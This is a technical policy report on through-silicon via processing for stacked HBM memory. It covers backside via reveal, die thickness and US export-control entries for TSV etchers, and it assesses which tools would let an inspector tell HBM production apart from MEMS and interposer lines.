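Wet chemicals can also expose the vias. 3D InCites (2014) describes a machine from the equipment maker SSEC that spins the wafer under a mixture of hydrofluoric and nitric acids, removing 10 µm of silicon a minute. Hydrofluoric acid also dissolves oxide, so the machine stops 2 µm above the vias and switches to an alkaline etchant that etches silicon more than 2,500 times as fast as oxide. SSEC's process goes straight from grinding to wet etching, so it needs neither a plasma etcher nor a silicon polisher.

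Mumford and colleagues also eliminated the need for a silicon polisher. Their etcher roughens the surface left by grinding at random, which breaks up the scratches, then smooths it, and repeats the cycle. This reduced the roughness from 200 nm to less than 6 nm, as smooth as a polished wafer. They cite an estimate that polishing accounts for up to half the cost of a reveal, and they estimate that smoothing and reveal together take about ten minutes per wafer. At that speed, three etch chambers running continuously could process 10,000 wafers a month. Mumford and Hopkins worked for SPTS, which makes the etcher, so their cost comparison should be treated with some caution, but they report that the process is already used in manufacturing.

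### Correcting uneven silicon

The layer of silicon over the vias is never perfectly even, because the glue, the carrier, the grinder and the original via etch all add variation. SPTS told 3D InCites in 2014 that the silicon left after grinding typically varied in thickness by 2.5 to 5 µm across a wafer, which is about as much as the vias are supposed to protrude.

Suppose the silicon over the vias is 9 µm thick at the centre of the wafer and 11.5 µm at the edge. An etch that removes 10 µm everywhere leaves the central vias sticking out by 1 µm, but those at the edge are still under 1.5 µm of silicon, so their dies are useless in a stack. For every via to protrude by at least 1 µm, the fab has to remove 12.5 µm, which leaves the central vias sticking out by 3.5 µm.

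| Silicon over vias, centre / edge (µm) | Etch depth, centre / edge (µm) | Via protrusion, centre / edge (µm) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 / 11.5 | 10 / 10 | 1 / still buried |
| 9 / 11.5 | 12.5 / 12.5 | 3.5 / 1 |
| 9 / 14 | 15 / 15 | 6 / 1 |
| 9 / 11.5 | 11 / 12.5 | 2 / 1 |

Tall tips are a problem for later polishing, where Kumar lists the mechanical strength of exposed vias as a concern. The first vias to emerge also spend the longest in the plasma. In the 12.5 µm etch, the central vias are exposed while the last 3.5 µm of silicon is etched away, and they lose about 0.035 µm of their oxide. A liner 0.25 µm thick can withstand that loss, but the oxide may be thinner at the bottom of the hole.

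A better remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to etch faster where the silicon is thicker. SPTS said it could tune its machine to do this, typically reducing the variation to 2 µm, or to 1.5 µm on exceptionally flat wafers from the Belgian research institute imec. The method can correct broad patterns, such as a thick centre, but not differences in depth between neighbouring vias. For vias 50 µm deep, a 2 per cent difference is 1 µm. A timing error of five seconds also changes the height of every tip by 0.75 µm at the etch rate of 9 µm a minute that SPTS reported.

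### Sealing the back and opening the copper

After the etch, the back of the wafer is bare silicon with thousands of oxide-covered posts on each die. The fab coats the whole surface with silicon nitride and silicon oxide. Kumar's process does this at 180 °C to protect the glue. The coating keeps copper out of the silicon and insulates the silicon from the metal contacts that the fab will add next. A CMP machine then polishes away the coating over the posts, along with their oxide caps, until the copper is exposed and level with the insulation around it. Polishing copper is safe at this stage because the coating protects the silicon from contamination.

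The height of the posts matters again during polishing. If the polisher leaves more than 1 µm of insulation on the silicon, a post only 1 µm tall stays covered. If it removes too much insulation, it can expose silicon next to bare copper, which the earlier steps were meant to prevent.

The coating can also help keep the wafer flat. Thin silicon bends easily, and a film with the right built-in stress can counteract the bending. An and Zhao promote one of Applied Materials' deposition machines as a way to control warpage in tall HBM stacks.

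The fab then forms metal pads or bumps over the exposed copper, much as it did on the front, and releases the wafer from its carrier. Depending on the glue, a machine may separate the two by shining a laser through a glass carrier, by heating the glue and sliding them apart, or by peeling. By then the thin wafer usually sits on tape stretched across a frame, because it can't support itself.

### How thin the dies have to be

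HBM4 raised the limit on stack height to 775 µm. The limit was 720 µm through HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). *Hot Chips 2026* also reports that SK hynix was mass-producing 12-high HBM4 in August 2026, while customers were still qualifying the 16-high version.

Published die thicknesses disagree, so it helps to check them against the available space. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* gives 7 µm as the gap between dies in Samsung's 12-high HBM3E. Hsu puts the gap in 16-high HBM4 at about 5 µm. Tom's Hardware says the 16-high version has half the gap of the 12-high version, so the 12-high gap would be about 10 µm. The averages below divide the remaining height among all the dies, including the base die.

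| Stack | Height limit (µm) | Assumed gap (µm) | Average die thickness (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-high HBM3E | 720 | 7 | 49 |
| 12-high HBM4 | 775 | 10 | 50 |
| 16-high HBM4 | 775 | 5 | 41 |

The memory dies with vias must be thinner than these averages because, as Patel and colleagues explain, the top die has to be much thicker to withstand handling. For the 12-high stacks, this fits TrendForce's range of 30 to 50 µm, which the materials supplier Brewer Science also gives in Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), which examined a commercial product, confirms that Samsung's HBM3E dies are thinner than its HBM3 dies. SK hynix says its move from 8 to 12 layers required dies 40 per cent thinner.

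For 16-high HBM4, Tom's Hardware reports dies of "around 50 microns", but they can't all be that thick, because fifteen such dies and sixteen gaps would already take up 830 µm. TrendForce reports that SK hynix showed a 16-high stack with 30 µm dies in January 2026, while Hsu calculated 20 to 25 µm. Dies of 30 µm would leave 245 µm for the base and top dies together, which seems ample. The 30 µm figure is better supported because it describes a stack that a company had built.

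An and Zhao say HBM dies are roughly one twenty-fifth as thick as conventional DRAM. That is 31 µm only if "conventional DRAM" means a full-thickness wafer. Packaging plants also grind ordinary memory chips, so the real difference is smaller.

Thinner dies leave less room for error in the reveal. A 2.5 µm variation is 5 per cent of the thickness of a 50 µm die but more than 8 per cent of a 30 µm one, and it is half the gap between dies in a 16-high stack. If all fifteen dies with vias were 1 µm too thick, the extra 15 µm would use up the height of three gaps. Polishing may also become riskier, as Mumford and colleagues report that conventional CMP tends to chip and crack wafers with less than about 35 µm of silicon left, which would include those for 16-high HBM4. But Applied Materials is selling a new polisher for HBM work, so the limit probably depends on the machine and the process.

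A higher limit on stack height could slightly reduce how much the dies must be thinned. TrendForce's *Industry Weigh 825–900 μm HBM Thickness for 20-High Stacks* (2026) reports talks about raising the limit for future products. With 5 µm gaps, a 20-high stack would average 32 µm per die under the present limit and 38 µm under a limit of 900 µm. Even the highest proposed limit would therefore require thinner dies than 16-high HBM4 does. ServeTheHome reports that hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly without bumps, would allow thicker dies within the same height.

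### Thinning without a reveal

Manufacturers thin wafers for many reasons unrelated to vias. A thinner chip fits into a slimmer package and sheds heat more easily, and makers of image sensors thin silicon to let light in. HBM makers also thin the wafers for their top dies, which have no vias to expose.

Extreme thinness doesn't prove a reveal either. In the via-last process that Kumar describes, the fab bonds, grinds and polishes the wafer before it cuts any vias. SPTS (2021) and imec ground, polished and plasma-etched a wafer to about 5 µm, far thinner than any HBM die, in preparation for cutting vias later. Tseng, in *A Precise Wafer Thinning Integration Process for nano-TSV Formation*, ground and etched away the silicon down to an oxide layer buried in the wafer. An inspector at either line would find bonders, grinders and silicon etchers, but no buried vias at the thinning stage.

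Ordinary thinning aims for a certain thickness or a buried layer. In a reveal, the fab measures its distance from the copper, etches past the ends of the vias without breaking their liners, and then insulates the back and polishes it until the copper shows. Evidence of a reveal is therefore more likely to be in the process recipes, measurement records and half-finished wafers than in the list of machines. A wafer taken from the line just after the etch would show whether the fab is doing a reveal, since the protruding vias form rows of posts 5 µm wide that are visible under an ordinary microscope.

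A confirmed reveal means that someone has already cut and filled vias in the wafer, on that site or elsewhere. Filled vias are almost as certain to be exposed later, because a via that ends inside the silicon is useless until then. So once an inspector has confirmed that a plant fills deep vias with copper, finding the reveal line shows where the vias are exposed but adds little evidence that the product is memory.

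The thickness of the finished wafers could also help identify the product. Amkor's *Through Silicon Via (TSV)*, a brochure from an American packaging company, gives a nominal thickness of 100 µm for interposer wafers after thinning, although customers can ask for less. HBM dies are 50 µm thick or less. A plant's owner could not easily pass off one as the other before the reveal, because the depth of the vias already fixes the approximate thickness of the die. To turn a wafer with 100 µm vias into 30 µm dies, the plant would have to remove 70 µm of copper from every via.

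## What a single tool can show

If one machine were both essential to HBM and rare elsewhere, an inspector could look for that machine and ignore the rest of the TSV module. The best candidates are the etchers at either end of the sequence. The first cuts the holes that every TSV requires, and the second exposes the copper from the back of the wafer.

One kind of machine is also easier to track than seven. Its sale leaves a record before the plant processes any wafers. Lam says all the major memory makers use its etchers, so its sales records would cover much of the industry. Suppliers also usually know where their machines end up. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, from the US export-control agency (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), lists warning signs for exporters. One is that a distributor with no factory orders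 equipment that the supplier would ordinarily customise or install for a known user.

A register of via etchers would work only if its definition left out most innocent buyers. The same US rule, which took effect in December 2024, contains an attempt at such a definition.

### Two entries in the US rule

The rule requires a licence to send certain chipmaking equipment to Macau or to a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the rule extended countrywide restrictions to more equipment for HBM, DRAM and advanced packaging (joining several dies closely in one unit). Two of the new entries concern TSVs.

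Entry 3B001.c.4 covers equipment designed for TSV etching that meets all of these conditions:

- It etches silicon at more than 7 µm a minute.
- The depth of the etch varies by no more than 2 per cent across a wafer.
- It can cut vias with an aspect ratio of at least 10:1.

The agency says that speed and evenness matter because high-volume manufacturing needs high throughput and few defects. The plant in the earlier example, which processes 10,000 wafers a month, would need two etch chambers at 6 or 7 µm a minute and four at 3.5 µm. A slow etcher would be good enough for a government hiding a small line, because one chamber at 3.5 µm a minute could cut the vias for about 100 wafers a day, which by the earlier estimate is enough memory for 1,600 H100s.

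The limit on uneven depth is harder to ignore because the vias should protrude by only 1 to 5 µm. If the depth of 50 µm vias varied by 5 per cent, the deepest would protrude 2.5 µm further than the shallowest, even before any grinding error. A patient operator could still make working stacks this way, but would have to discard more dies.

Entry 3B001.c.3 covers dry etchers for the backside reveal. The machine must have at least two independent radio-frequency power sources and two independent gas sources. Typically, one power source controls the density of the plasma and another controls how hard its ions hit the wafer. Separate gas sources let the operator adjust the chemistry. Many ordinary plasma etchers have these features, so the first two conditions exclude few machines.

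The other two conditions are more specific. The etcher must compensate for differences in wafer thickness left by the grinder, and it must have "endpoint detection" for TSV reveal, an instrument that senses when the etch has gone far enough. The agency set these conditions because a volume manufacturer has to remove a very precise thickness of silicon from uneven wafers. Someone etching sensors doesn't need to detect emerging vias, so this detector is the most informative feature in either entry.

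A manufacturer could avoid c.3 by using a wet-etching machine such as SSEC's, because c.3 applies only to dry etching. The neighbouring entry for wet processing concerns removing silicon-germanium, so it doesn't cover this use either. The manufacturer could also time the reveal without a detector, but would have to reject more wafers. Buying the detector separately might not avoid the control, because 3B001 includes specially designed components and accessories.

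Another weakness is that c.4 depends on what the maker designed the machine to do. An etcher designed for sensor trenches could match all three numbers and still not be "designed for" TSVs. An inspector would have to check sales documents and process recipes to tell the difference.

### Testing the 10:1 limit

The agency says it believes that a ratio of 10:1 or more describes the TSVs in advanced packaging "but not the TSVs used in legacy processes". It doesn't define legacy processes or cite measurements. The vias described earlier allow a rough test of this claim.

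| Via | Aspect ratio | Meets the limit? | Suitable for current HBM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 µm wide in a 30 µm die | 6 | No | Yes, if the maker keeps the older width |
| Hwang and colleagues, 1 × 7 µm | 7 | No | No, too shallow |
| Copper-grain study, 12 × 110 µm | 9.2 | No | No, too deep |
| 3 µm wide in a 30 µm die | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Kumar, 5 × 50 µm | 10 | Yes | Yes, in thicker dies |
| Hwang and Kalaiselvan, 10 × 100 µm | 10 | Yes | No, too deep |
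| Zhang and colleagues, 3 × 50 µm | 17 | Yes | Possibly, in thicker dies |

The aspect-ratio limit does not reliably identify memory stacking. A 10 by 100 µm via, about the right depth for an interposer, meets it, but a via that could serve in 16-high HBM4 does not unless the maker also narrows the hole. The limit also doesn't separate new processes from old ones, since Kumar's slides show that logic and memory makers were already converging on 10:1 in 2012.

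The entry is less likely to miss a real HBM line than the table implies, because it concerns what the machine can do. An HBM maker cutting vias with an aspect ratio of 6 may well use an etcher that can reach 10. For the same reason, the entry can also apply to a company that buys a capable machine and only cuts shallow holes with it.

Ten is also an awkward threshold because so many vias have almost exactly that ratio. A 50 µm via that narrows from 5.2 µm at the mouth to 4.8 µm at the floor has a ratio of either 9.6 or 10.4, depending on where the width is measured. The entry has no technical note on how to measure the ratio or test the etch rate. Etching slows as a hole gets deeper and when the pattern exposes more silicon, so the same machine could meet the entry's criteria on one test wafer but not on another.

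A high aspect ratio is weak evidence of stacking unless the material and size of the hole are also known. Ordinary DRAM capacitors need holes with far higher ratios than through-silicon vias, and another entry in the rule covers etchers that cut them at more than 30:1. Those holes are less than 40 nm across and go through insulating material rather than silicon. An inspector who asked a DRAM fab only for "high-aspect-ratio etchers" would get a long list of machines unrelated to stacking.

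Manufacturers also adapt to published numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its definition of advanced DRAM because the old one, based on the spacing of circuit features, let fabs raise memory density by using more compact cells and stacking dies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), a US trade group, recounts a similar problem with processors. The agency once used 50 billion transistors as a warning sign, then worried that a customer could order a chip just under that number and have a packaging company build it into something more powerful. A toolmaker could similarly advertise an etcher rated for 9.5:1 to stay just under a published limit.

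The most important limitation for a treaty is that the agency wanted to separate advanced chips from older ones and had no need to separate HBM from other stacked memory. Its new definition counts DRAM as advanced if it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, measured over a whole stack. SK hynix's HBM3 dies hold 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, so a stack of even two dies at that density would exceed the limit. Stacked server memory is therefore likely to count as advanced, just as HBM does. Even a perfect version of the etcher entry would leave an inspector unable to tell the two apart.

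The rule identifies the finished product much more clearly. It defines controlled HBM as memory with bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack or package. SK hynix's HBM4 moves about 2,000 gigabytes per second through a die of about 141 square millimetres, which gives roughly 14, about seven times the threshold.

### The other uses of each machine

Companies use deep etchers to make accelerometers, gyroscopes, microphones, inkjet nozzles and power chips with deep trenches. An etcher sold for TSVs narrows the possible buyers to companies that want vertical connections, but interposers and stacked logic chips need those too.

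Oxide deposition is much weaker evidence, because nearly every chip has insulating layers between its wires. The sputtering machines that apply the barrier and seed layers are also used for ordinary copper wiring, which needs the same two layers. Packaging companies use sputtering to prepare a surface for solder bumps. A machine that directs metal into deep holes, such as the one Novellus sold, is somewhat stronger evidence.

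Copper platers make chip wiring, bumps and the wiring inside packages, so the bath and recipe are better evidence of a plater's use than the machine itself. A long plating time alone is ambiguous, because tall copper pillars also take a long time to grow, but additives chosen to fill deep vias from the bottom would be strong evidence of TSVs. An inspector who could confirm that the bath contained these additives would learn more from the plater than from the via etcher.

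CMP machines are standard in modern logic and memory fabs. Grinders are nearly as common across the industry because most chips are thinner than the wafers they came from, but they are often in packaging plants instead of fabs.

A temporary bonder is more unusual, because ordinary memory wafers can be ground on adhesive tape. Bonding a wafer to a temporary carrier is useful when the wafer is very thin and needs further processing. Makers of thin power chips and gallium arsenide radio chips need to do this, as do some packaging companies. An inspector should not confuse temporary bonders with the permanent bonders that camera-chip and MEMS makers often use.

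The machines below are ranked from most to least informative. The ranking is a judgement based on their uses, not a count of the sites that own them.

| Machine | What finding it suggests | Entry in 3B001 |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal etcher with via endpoint detection | Someone is exposing buried vias | c.3 |
| Etcher designed for TSVs | Someone is cutting vertical connections | c.4, if it meets the limits |
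| Temporary bonder | Someone is processing very thin wafers | None |
| Copper plater, bath unknown | Copper wiring, bumps or vias | None |
| Sputtering machine | Metal layers of almost any kind | Only for other specific processes |
| Grinder | Thinning for almost any product | None |
| Oxide deposition machine | Chipmaking | Only for other specific processes |
| CMP machine | Chipmaking | None |

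A tool's place in this order can depend on where it is found. A temporary bonder needs no explanation in a power-chip factory, but it would need one in a DRAM fab that claims to make only unstacked memory, because Patel and colleagues list it among the tools that a fab adds to make HBM. A via etcher there would be even harder to explain. Similarly, under the US rule, if a factory that makes older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping.

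The argument for relying on a single tool is strongest in a DRAM fab, where the main plausible uses of a via etcher are HBM, other stacked memory and research. In an unknown factory, it could have many purposes. Even in a DRAM fab, the inspector still has to find out which use applies, and finding the other machines in the module wouldn't settle that, because stacked server memory needs them too.

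### Steps missing from the control lists

The US list covers the first and last etches but little in between. The only plating entry in 3B001 is for cobalt, not copper. The list covers copper sputtering when a machine combines it with a cobalt or ruthenium layer, but TSVs normally have a tantalum or titanium barrier. One entry for plasma deposition covers insulating films 6 to 20 nm thick, far thinner than the 250 to 800 nm liners in published TSVs. 3B001 has no entry for CMP machines, grinders or bonders.

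Some of these machines may fall under 3B991, a broad entry for other chipmaking equipment. *Classification Details*, an online guide to the US list, gives anti-terrorism as the only reason for control under that entry, which usually means much looser restrictions. The restrictions are tighter if the buyer is on a US blacklist. The December 2024 rule extends licence requirements to many foreign-made tools in 3B991 for some Chinese companies that the agency links to advanced chipmaking.

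The rule also shows how a government might track ordinary machines without banning them. It lets suppliers send less sensitive equipment to one blacklisted company's older factories if they notify the agency 45 days before shipment, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the equipment isn't making advanced chips. A treaty could apply the same conditions to platers and bonders at DRAM fabs without having to decide in advance whether each machine was for HBM.

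Japan and the Netherlands keep their own control lists. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023, and the Dutch additions that year concentrated on lithography and certain deposition machines. Both sets of controls predate the US entries for through-silicon via tools, so any matching entries would have to come from later amendments. The US rule exempts many foreign-made tools from countries it trusts to run their own controls, and CSIS names Japan and the Netherlands as the kind of country the exemptions are meant to reward. A grinder from the Japanese company Disco could therefore be subject to Japanese controls alone.

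China's export list does not record sales between a Chinese toolmaker and a Chinese fab, so it would be less useful for finding a secret HBM line in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security says China funds domestic makers of chip equipment. A treaty would therefore need records of domestic sales and transfers as well as exports.

### Innocent buyers and the MATCH Act

The agency seems unsure how many innocent companies buy via etchers. It put them in 3B001, which it describes as equipment used exclusively or designed specifically for making advanced chips. It moved seven other kinds of machine to a less restrictive entry because factories making older chips also use them. But it promised to review applications for c.4 etchers case by case where its other rules on users and end uses do not apply. That promise would make little sense if every buyer were making advanced chips.

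Public comments might have shown who those buyers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) extended the comment period on the December rule when it issued a second rule in January 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association's comments on the January rule, dated 14 March, focus on processors. The association asked the agency to exempt small chips, prototype wafers and test chips, and to leave non-working "dummy" transistors out of its transistor counts. The last request shows that a transistor count, like the 10:1 limit, can need a rule for how to measure it. The association had commented separately on the December rule on 28 February, so the March document is poor evidence of whether its members objected to the via limits.

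The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would make the definition of a via etcher much more important. AIP's bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), shows that the bill was introduced in the House on 2 April 2026 and that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Ricketts argues that China evades current controls through front companies and that US allies' controls are weaker.

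The version offered in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), treats everything in 3B001 as "key chokepoint" equipment, including both TSV entries. Other machines, such as platers, grinders and bonders, would qualify mainly if no country of concern made comparable ones in high volume, or if the United States or an allied supplier already had a policy of presuming denial for them.

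For chokepoint equipment, the bill would require licences throughout China, with a presumption of refusal. A Chinese interposer maker seeking a via etcher can now hope for case-by-case review, but under the bill it would probably be turned down. The bill exempts existing factories that foreign companies own and operate, which would presumably include SK hynix's DRAM fab in Wuxi. The exemption may be sensible trade policy, but a via etcher at that fab would be unusually informative.

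The committee version also requires licences for servicing, which it defines to include repairs, software updates, training and process adjustments. Records of these licences could be more useful to an inspector than a sales record, because a request to adjust a via etch suggests that the plant is using the machine.

The committee text has a presumption of denial at certain facilities where an earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), called for outright denial. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* warns that writing equipment controls into law would make them almost impossible to change. The committee version would expire after five years, but that is still a long time to keep a 10:1 limit unchanged while via widths and die thicknesses are changing.

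The bill's future was uncertain in December 2026. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip measures on 3 December. Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the law on chipmaking equipment might be delayed until the following year.

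Stricter controls could also make via etchers harder to track. The Semiconductor Industry Association warns that export controls lead foreign customers to replace US technology with products from other suppliers. If Chinese buyers expected a refusal, they would have less reason to apply for a licence and more reason to buy a Chinese machine. The US government would then no longer learn from licence applications who wanted a via etcher and where they planned to install it.

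## Steps that MEMS lines lack

Makers of motion sensors and microphones are the most obvious innocent buyers of deep etchers. They make micro-electromechanical systems (MEMS), which are chips with moving parts, such as the small silicon weight on springs in an accelerometer or the vibrating membrane in a microphone. If most MEMS lines also had the rest of the TSV module, an inspector would learn little more from finding the full sequence than from finding the etcher.

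### Making a motion sensor

Many accelerometers start as a silicon-on-insulator wafer, which has a thin top layer of silicon, a buried layer of oxide and thick silicon underneath. *Design of freeform geometries in a MEMS accelerometer* describes a process in which the top layer is 50 µm thick. A deep etcher cuts the outlines of the moving parts through this layer and trenches through the thick silicon from the back. Hydrofluoric acid vapour then dissolves the oxide under the accelerometer's weight so that the weight can move. The trenches separate the chips, so the wafer does not need sawing.

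A gyroscope works best at low pressure, so its maker bonds a second wafer over it as a lid. *Substrate-decoupled, bulk-acoustic wave gyroscopes* describes a sealed cavity at 1 to 10 torr, at most about 1.3 per cent of atmospheric pressure. In this design, vias in the lid carry the signals out without breaking the seal.

Many sensors have no vias. The Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap's *MEMS and Sensor Integration* (2026), an industry planning document, says that manufacturers still place the sensor and its electronics side by side and join them with fine wires, or stack the two chips and wire them at the edges. The gyroscope in *Optimal Design of a Center Support Quadruple Mass Gyroscope (CSQMG)* also uses wires. Its makers bonded silicon to glass, thinned the silicon to about 100 µm with potassium hydroxide and cut the moving parts with a deep etcher, but made no vias.

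A sensor that has vias is a fairer comparison with HBM. Sordo, Collini and colleagues, in *Through Silicon Vias in MEMS packaging, a review*, describe a motion sensor under development at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. The sensor is in a vacuum and has vias through a lid about 400 µm thick.

| Step of the TSV module | What SINTEF does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deep etch | Cuts cavities for the moving parts and rectangular holes through the lid | Present |
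| Oxide liner | Grows oxide on the bare silicon lid at high temperature | Present in another form |
| Barrier and seed | Nothing | Absent |
| Copper plating | Fills the holes with doped polysilicon, deposited from a gas | Absent |
| Polishing | Removes the excess polysilicon with a dry process | Present in another form |
| Backside reveal | Nothing, because the holes already pass through the lid | Absent |

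SINTEF has good reasons to avoid copper. It bonds the lid directly to the sensor wafer at a temperature that rules out metal layers. Copper also expands more when heated, which could distort the sealed cavity and change the pressure inside.

### How MEMS etching differs from via etching

Etch depth is a poor way to tell MEMS from HBM. The accelerometer's top layer is 50 µm thick and the gyroscope's is 40 µm, about the depth of the vias in HBM. Aspect ratio doesn't help either. Sordo and colleagues cite trenches 500 µm deep with a ratio of 80:1, and round holes with a ratio above 20:1. An etcher capable of either would easily pass the 10:1 test in the US export rule.

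The shape of the etched pattern is a more useful sign of memory stacking. MEMS makers cut long slots, comb-like fingers and wide cavities, while an HBM maker cuts thousands of identical small round holes in every die. The difference would be visible on the lithography masks, or on an etched wafer under an ordinary microscope.

MEMS makers also have less need for an even etch when they use silicon-on-insulator wafers. The buried oxide stops the etch, so if the machine cuts faster at the edge of the wafer, the operator can let it run until the centre reaches the oxide too. An HBM via has no such layer beneath it. A MEMS maker that pays extra for an etcher with less than 2 per cent variation in depth may have a good reason, such as etching cavities in ordinary wafers, but an inspector should ask what the reason is.

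Wafer size may be the most practical difference. Researchers often use 100 mm wafers, and commercial MEMS lines mostly use 150 or 200 mm. According to Silex Microsystems' *Silex intends to list its shares on Nasdaq Stockholm* (2026), the Swedish company had the highest MEMS revenue in 2025 of any foundry that makes only MEMS, and it runs a single 200 mm plant. STMicroelectronics' *Our strategic programs* describes a 200 mm plant at Agrate, Italy, that the company is turning over to high-volume MEMS. HBM makers use 300 mm wafers, which don't fit in a 200 mm etcher or plating machine. Cutting a 300 mm memory wafer down to 200 mm is possible but would waste more than half its area.

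### Vias without copper

Silex developed its best-known via around 2003 for a customer who wanted a smaller microphone for mobile phones. Himes (2013), in *Vertical through-wafer insulation*, explains how the company makes it. The starting wafer contains so much phosphorus that the silicon itself conducts. A deep etcher cuts a ring-shaped trench through the wafer, and Silex fills the trench with insulator. The post of silicon left inside the ring is the via, so the process needs no plating step. A typical post is 100 µm wide and 430 µm tall, with a resistance of 0.5 to 1 ohm.

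This line ran at production scale, peaking at 2,000 wafers a month and shipping more than 50,000 by 2013. It did not use thin wafers. Himes points out that a wafer 300 to 430 µm thick is strong enough to handle without a carrier, so the line needed no temporary bonding or release.

Other MEMS manufacturers use similar posts. Teledyne DALSA's *TSVs* describes silicon vias as standard on the company's platform for motion sensors. Bosch's *Advanced packaging* lists vias through up to 300 µm of silicon, insulated by an air gap and spaced 120 to 150 µm apart. Silex can place its vias closer together, with a spacing of less than 50 µm according to Bauer's *High Density Through Wafer Via Technology*. That is not far from the roughly 40 µm that Patel and colleagues report for HBM, so spacing alone does not reliably distinguish MEMS vias from those in stacked memory.

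Doped polysilicon is the main alternative to silicon posts. *Mapping stresses in high aspect ratio polysilicon electrical through-wafer interconnects* (2015) notes that it survives high temperatures and suits ordinary chip processes. A company can therefore make the vias first and build the sensor afterwards. The vias can also go in the electronics. The patent application *Through Silicon Via (TSV) Formation in Integrated Circuits* covers a motion sensor bonded to the back of a logic chip that has polysilicon vias with aspect ratios of 12 to 30. The application's owner could have a legitimate use for an etcher designed for TSVs, and could buy one that meets the US definition.

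Some polysilicon vias do start as blind holes. Vehmas and Luoto made vias of this kind in a wafer that they could grind from the back. Such grinding is a form of via reveal, but a much simpler one because there is no copper to smear.

A third type of via has a metal lining and a hollow centre. Bosch coats the walls of holes up to 50 µm deep with tungsten. Silex plates copper onto the walls from both sides of the wafer, and the hollow centre lets the metal flex as it heats. A production line for these vias may need a seed layer and a copper plater, but it doesn't need the additives that make copper grow from the bottom of a hole.

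Sensors can use these vias because sensor signals are weak and slow. SINTEF designed each via for about 50 ohms and 0.7 picofarads, and a simple circuit with those values passes signals of up to several gigahertz. The Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap describes a medical accelerometer that delivers at most 5,300 readings a second.

An HBM maker could not easily switch to the same materials to avoid detection. *TSV Through Silicon Vias*, by the Finnish wafer maker Okmetic, reports 10 to 15 ohms for a polysilicon via 30 µm wide and 200 µm deep. Resistance is proportional to length and inversely proportional to the square of the width, so a 5 by 50 µm polysilicon via would have nine times as much, or 90 to 135 ohms. A solid copper via of that size would have about 0.04 ohms. Vias in HBM also carry power, and a current of only 1 milliampere would cause a drop of about 0.1 volts across each polysilicon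 via. DRAM runs on little more than 1 volt, and the current may have to pass through a dozen dies. Polysilicon also normally needs about 600 °C to deposit, well above the 400 °C limit for via-middle wafers.

### MEMS foundries that do use copper

Several MEMS foundries fill vias with copper. They publish their via dimensions to attract customers, so the figures show what a line can do but give little indication of how many copper wafers it ships.

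| Source of the via | Width × depth (µm) | Aspect ratio | Wafer size (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teledyne DALSA | 5 × 100 | 20 | 200 |
| Atomica, smaller via | 15 × 50 | 3.3 | 150 or 200 |
| Atomica, larger via | 50 × 250 | 5 | 150 or 200 |
| HBM (estimated) | 3–5 × 25–50 | About 10 | 300 |

Teledyne DALSA's via is as narrow as those in HBM and twice as deep as the deepest of them. To make it, the company must have most of the TSV process module. But it etches these vias last, in wafers it has already bonded and thinned, so the line doesn't need a backside reveal step.

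The American foundry Atomica is a harder case. Its page about copper via wafers lists deep etching, a dielectric layer, a seed layer and copper plating, and offers to polish, insulate and add metal to the back. These steps make up nearly the whole module, although Atomica sells the wafers for interposers. The dimensions in Atomica's *Through Silicon Vias (TSVs) and Interposers* are the best evidence that it isn't making memory, because a via 15 µm wide is at least three times as wide as one in current HBM.

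The same page mentions products with nearly 140,000 metal-filled vias per wafer. On a 200 mm wafer that is 4.5 per square millimetre, compared with about 140 on an HBM4 die. Atomica's design rules permit a higher density than these current products have. They let vias occupy up to 5 per cent of the wafer, which would allow about 280 of the smaller vias per square millimetre.

Other copper vias for MEMS are too large to be mistaken for memory vias. Electronics360 reported in 2017 that the foundry Micralyne offered copper, gold or silver in vias at least 40 µm wide. *Bottom-Up Copper Filling of Large Scale Through Silicon Vias for MEMS Technology* (Josell, Moffat and colleagues, 2018) describes filling vias 125 µm wide and 600 µm deep in under seven hours. Each holds about 7,500 times as much copper as a via 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep.

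Even with copper vias, a MEMS wafer usually stays fairly thick, because the moving parts need support. Fraunhofer ENAS's *Packaging and (heterogeneous) integration (2D, 2.5D, 3D)* names this thickness as the main difficulty in cutting vias through an accelerometer. *3D wafer level packaging by using Cu-through silicon vias* (2017) aimed for a finished accelerometer 350 to 400 µm thick, for products as slim as smart cards. The foundry X-FAB (2019) presented a concept with copper vias in a 200 µm wafer. X-FAB would grind the wafer only after bonding it permanently to a 400 µm carrier, so no one would have to handle a thin wafer or detach it from a carrier.

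Stacked chips are not a reliable sign of memory either. Evertiq's *STMicro with industry first* reports that STMicroelectronics was already using TSVs in volume production to connect several stacked dies in one sensor package. A sensor maker also doesn't need to do its own via work. Silicon Semiconductor's *ASE Collaborates on Leading MEMS Device with Bosch Sensortec* reports that the packaging company ASE supplied expertise in TSVs and wafer-level packaging for an accelerometer.

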